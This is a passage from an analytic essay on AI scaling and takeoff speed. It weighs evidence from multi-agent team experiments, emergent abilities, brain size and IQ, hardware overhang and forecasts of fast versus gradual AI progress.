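One benefit of extra agents is speed. Amdahl's law, a standard formula for parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up from n workers as 1/((1 − s) + s/n), where s is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. With s = 0.9, five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and even 10,000 agents can't reach ten times. With s = 0.5, no number of agents can work more than twice as fast as one. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares real teams with this law on tasks such as writing a library of mathematical functions. Teams generally gained more speed on tasks that divide easily, though results varied between models.

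It is less clear whether a larger team can solve harder problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that adding more soon stops helping with harder problems. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data so far.

How much extra agents help depends heavily on the kind of task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies a classification from social psychology to teams of up to 30 agents. In a disjunctive task, one correct member is enough, so extra agents work like extra attempts. In a compensatory task, the team averages its members' judgements, which helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.1, a standard statistical formula implies that ten agents provide as much evidence as 5.3 independent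 ones, a hundred provide as much as 9.2, and no number provides more than 10. The errors of copies of one model may well be more strongly correlated. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes running a small pilot to estimate whether a team has such a ceiling.

Coordination also has drawbacks. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, and performance rose to a peak and then fell. On logic and abstract algebra, accuracy dropped substantially as the team grew. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that going from 10 to 20 agents generally raised total output for competent models but lowered each agent's efficiency, from 95% to 30% for GPT-5-mini. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that teams of up to seven generally did better as they grew, although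 with one model a team of three beat a team of five.

A fair test must also compare the team with a single agent that has similar resources. Epoch AI's *why future ai agents will be trained to work together* cites an Anthropic research system in which a team of agents beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a coding test, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons found a statistically significant difference in score. Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested six team designs with the older model GPT-4.1 under matched conditions. At most one beat the single agent on average, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower.

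*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) seems to give the best short summary of these experiments. Across 180 configurations, teams of agents did much better than single agents on work that divides into parallel parts, but worse on work that must be done step by step.

Mathematics with computer-checked proofs suits teams unusually well, because agents can work on separate parts and a program can check each one. This may be why the largest teams have succeeded there, while small teams often disappoint elsewhere. Team organization is also improving. Martin reports that Anthropic's early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of the project. Later, a shared database was enough for 1,000 agents to divide up the work. An exponent estimated from a poorly organized team of ten may therefore be a bad predictor of how much a well-organized team of a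 thousand would achieve.

### Tasks that need a minimum amount of hardware

The fourth kind of evidence AI Impacts named was tasks that become possible only with more hardware. In a simple case from Anthropic's experiments, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine made a team of 1,000 possible.

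*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, versions of the model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters. If such jumps are real, a modest increase in hardware could produce a large and unexpected gain in ability.

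Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps usually come from how the tests are scored. If a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90% will see its score go from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden breakthrough. They found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement became smooth.

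Different scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) partly reconciled such jumps with gradual improvement. At each size, the researchers trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. Some learned the task and others did not, and the share that learned it changed gradually with size. A developer who trains one model at each size can therefore see a jump even though the probability of success changes smoothly.

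The dispute is only partly settled. All-or-nothing scoring clearly exaggerates many jumps, and average prediction error improves smoothly, but it is still difficult to forecast when a model will become able to do a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues made some progress in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). By giving small models extra training on a task, they could in some cases predict whether a model with four times the compute (only two doublings) would be able to do it.

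For practical purposes, though, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. The AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. If an agent completes each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. A partial-credit score would show a small improvement, but the attack would succeed more than twenty times as often.

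## Brain size and hardware overhang as arguments for a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff is a quick transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Extra hardware could cause one only if it greatly improves performance that matters, someone can add a lot of it at once, and the opportunity to do so opens suddenly. If extra hardware helps a lot but arrives gradually, for instance, AI improves gradually too.

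AI Impacts examined arguments of this kind in February 2018. It asked whether there was likely to be a discontinuity, a single advance that pushes some measure far above its past trend, around the development of AGI. It measured the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Discontinuities of more than ten years seemed rare in the history of technology, and the group had verified only about five. It found none of the arguments that AGI would be an exception convincing, but considered the question open.

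### What brains suggest about returns to hardware

Humans achieve far more than other apes, though their brains are not so different. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. If neurons are the hardware and the general layout of a primate brain is the algorithm, only about 1.6 doublings of hardware separate these apes from humans.

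Humans with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to analyse them gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Earlier estimates were often higher, such as 0.51 in the first brain-scanning study of healthy men and 0.33 in the first meta-analysis, in 2005. Pietschnig and colleagues think that selective reporting inflates their own figure too. But weaker intelligence tests understate the relation. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 in studies with the best tests and 0.19 in studies with good ones.

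Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, used a single large British sample and found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence after adjusting for age and sex. Their data also allow an estimate of IQ points per doubling of brain volume. The average volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111, or 9.5%. Some of this spread comes from the difference between men and women, which they estimate at about 1.4 standard deviations. Within each sex, the spread is about 8%.

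With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, people whose brains are one standard deviation (8%) larger than average score 3.6 IQ points above average (0.24 × 15). Doubling a brain's volume takes nine successive 8% increases, so it corresponds to 9 × 3.6, or about 32 IQ points. If each extra cubic centimetre adds the same number of points instead, a doubling is 12.5 standard deviations and corresponds to 45 points.

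| Correlation | IQ points per standard deviation of volume | Per doubling, if equal percentage increases add equal points | Per doubling, if equal volumes add equal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (lowest estimate) | 1.5 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.24 (combined studies) | 3.6 | 32 | 45 |
| 0.276 (UK Biobank) | 4.1 | 37 | 52 |
| 0.37 (highest estimate) | 5.6 | 50 | 69 |

Most of these figures exceed the 20 points per doubling that AI Impacts had imagined in 2017, but they are unreliable. A brain three standard deviations above average, which fewer than one person in 700 has, is only about 26% larger than average. That is a third of a doubling, so the effect of the remaining two thirds has to be extrapolated. Even within the human range, the slope wrongly predicts that men, whose brains are larger on average, would score about five points higher than women. Cox and colleagues note that studies find little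 or no difference.

The calculation also treats a correlation as a cause, which genetic research gives some support for doing. A review by Lee and Morris (2025) explains that the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher IQ, so differences between families can't be the whole explanation. It also reports that all 24 of the genetic variants most clearly linked to brain volume in one study affected IQ in the same direction, while only 62% of 243 variants linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) had found a similar asymmetry using years of education. This is what one would expect if brain size is one of many things that affect intelligence. However, the pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suggest that volume may stand in for something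 else, such as the number of neurons in critical regions. In that case, the effect of adding hardware could be much larger or smaller than the table implies.

Comparisons between species also suggest that the number of neurons matters. AI Impacts had proposed looking at brain size relative to body size, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* cites studies in which absolute brain size predicted primates' performance much better. Crows and their relatives do about as well as primates with much larger brains, and have similar numbers of neurons in the relevant part of the brain. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, an African elephant has 5.6 billion neurons in its cerebral cortex, fewer than a chimpanzee (about 8 billion) or a gorilla (about 9 billion), despite its far larger brain. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* found that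 brain size predicted memory across 41 species, although the memory scores were noisy.

*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* questions this argument, calling the evidence ambiguous even for primates, the most studied group. If more neurons make an animal cleverer, the effect should also appear within a species. Experiments found it in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice.

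Even a firm relation between brain size and success at opening a puzzle box would not give an exponent for AI, because nobody knows how to convert that success into scientific discoveries. Larger brains are also organized differently. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that as brains grow, neurons in different regions move farther apart and the cortex reorganizes into more separate modules. Comparisons between species therefore mix the effects of hardware and design, as do the historical ratings of chess programs.

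AI Impacts raised a different objection to the comparison with apes. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for science or engineering. By that standard, it is unclear whether humans were an unusually large improvement on earlier hominids. An engineer who aimed for human-like achievements from the start could perhaps make a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse, in which case there would be no great leap in ability between the two sizes. The group also suggested that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of pooling knowledge.

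This is a good reason not to infer a steep exponent from the gap between apes and humans, but it doesn't show that returns are poor. AI Impacts acknowledged that more research could make the argument from brains compelling.

### How much hardware could be waiting

AI Impacts explains that in a hardware overhang, many powerful AI systems would probably exist soon after the first, because the hardware for them would already be there. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI systems would be rare at first.

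Today's way of building AI tends to produce an overhang, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running takes about two. The computation that trained DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens would therefore let the finished model process 4.2 trillion. If the training had taken 90 days, the same machines could afterwards run about 54,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because hardware runs less efficiently when generating text than when training. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog points out that anyone with the model could therefore run many copies of it as soon as a single training run produces a capability that nobody had before.

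People also use "overhang" when software makes such poor use of existing machines that a better program could do far more with them, or when hardware keeps improving while a ban or an agreement holds back AI development.

In 2020, a year before the article on Stockfish 8's diminishing returns, Hippke published an experiment that used the same program to measure how inefficient software affected computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and older programs, then converted the search speeds into the speeds of older computers. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, compared with about 70 million for a 1994 home computer with a 100 MHz Intel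 486 processor. The largest gap between Stockfish and the programs of the time was two to three orders of magnitude of computation, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

The experiment shows that chess had an overhang in the 1990s, but not that it still has one, because programmers may since have made most of the available improvements. Some tasks never had an overhang. For example, almost anyone's first method for adding two whole numbers is close to the best possible.

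Also, programmers in 1994 probably could not have written Stockfish 8. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* notes that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs comes from playing or analysing huge numbers of games on large computers. Hippke also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, far more than a typical 486 machine had. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on a neural network, was less efficient on old hardware and needed about twice the computation of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. If AGI needs special chips or a lot of memory, most of the world's older computers will be useless for it.

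The size of any hardware overhang for AGI is debatable. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that fairly modest hardware could run a human-level system at a fifth of human speed or faster. If that is right, the world already has an enormous overhang and lacks only the software.

A temporary halt to AI development would be a less attractive policy if it could lead to an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of a technology that progressed steadily, was interrupted from outside, and then caught up in a burst made possible by better inputs.

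Land speed records came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, though speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend. Fibre-optic cables showed a clearer pause and recovery, but the pause had a technical cause, which was that the next generation needed three changes at once.

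The essay gives several reasons why examples are lacking. Governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and skilled workers leave a field that they expect to stagnate, and a pause in AI would reduce the demand that pays for better AI chips. A commenter on the essay at AI Impacts objected that AI may be unusual because its bottleneck may be computation, which would keep getting cheaper. But even if chips kept improving at the recent 49% a year through a five-year pause, a given budget would buy only about seven times as much computation by the end, a little under three doublings. That could produce a noticeable jump, but hardly a thousandfold one. The lack of precedents is also weak evidence about an overhang that appears because someone has just written the software.

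### Whether the opportunity would open suddenly

AI Impacts' main reply to the hardware argument was that if extra hardware produces outsized gains, developers will already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reach any given level of AI. It would be surprising if they left such a cheap improvement until last.

The group made the same point with the example of a gun. If a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires just under that speed, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster one. Speed may therefore jump without a jump in value for money.

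AI Impacts gave a similar reply to the argument that the first AGI could be copied many times. A developer who finishes a new audio player can put it on millions of computers immediately, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. In the same way, thousands of copies of the first AGI would replace thousands of copies of a system that was almost as good. The group accepted that human-level software arriving in 2018 would have spread to a lot of hardware and caused a discontinuity. But it argued that copying would only have amplified a leap already made by the software, which would have been far better than anything else available.

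The economic reply assumes that developers can foresee the gains from extra hardware and have software that can exploit them. A late conceptual advance could make both assumptions false. Extra hardware would bring little until the advance came, so nobody would buy much of it for AI, but whoever had the idea could then use all the hardware that people had bought for other reasons. There might also be no almost-as-good predecessor, since a system built just before the discovery would lack the idea that made the hardware useful.

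*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways the last step to AGI could produce a leap in capability. There may be only a few breakthroughs left, so that the last one covers a large part of the distance. Or the last step may supply a missing gear, a part without which the others do little. For example, a computer simulation of a human brain would presumably be of little use at 99% complete. If the last step is instead getting enough hardware, there would be a leap only if a system with slightly too little hardware were much less capable.

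AI Impacts allowed for this possibility, which it called "one algorithm". It replied that large discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on the history of other technologies, from which we can infer little about how many ideas AGI still needs.

Developers in 2026 are already buying hardware on a large scale rather than leaving it until last. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. If the amount of computing they buy grows in line with both this spending and the improvement in chips, it rises about 2.7-fold a year. A 64-fold increase, as in AI Impacts' original example, would then take a little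 over four years, which is very fast for an industry but much slower than scaling up all at once.

The same spending makes a late breakthrough more dangerous, because more hardware than ever would be available when it came. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. None of this shows whether the next improvements will come steadily or in one large step.

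A takeoff could be fast even without a sudden step, or discontinuity. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes the views of several well-known forecasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects a discontinuity. Paul Christiano does not, but he still expects growth to accelerate, with the world economy at one stage doubling in about a year. The economist Robin Hanson also expects no discontinuity, but he thinks the economy might start doubling every few weeks or months.

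Falling costs could make powerful AI common soon after it first appears, even without a hardware overhang at the start. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the first AGI cost 100 times a human's wage to run and its cost fell at that rate, it would cost the same as a human in less than two years.

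Measuring discontinuities in years of past progress can also mislead when the trend is this steep. If a discovery cut the cost of running AGI a thousandfold overnight, data centres that had been running a thousand copies could run a million. Yet that would amount to only about 2.7 years of progress at the current rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts used to identify large discontinuities.
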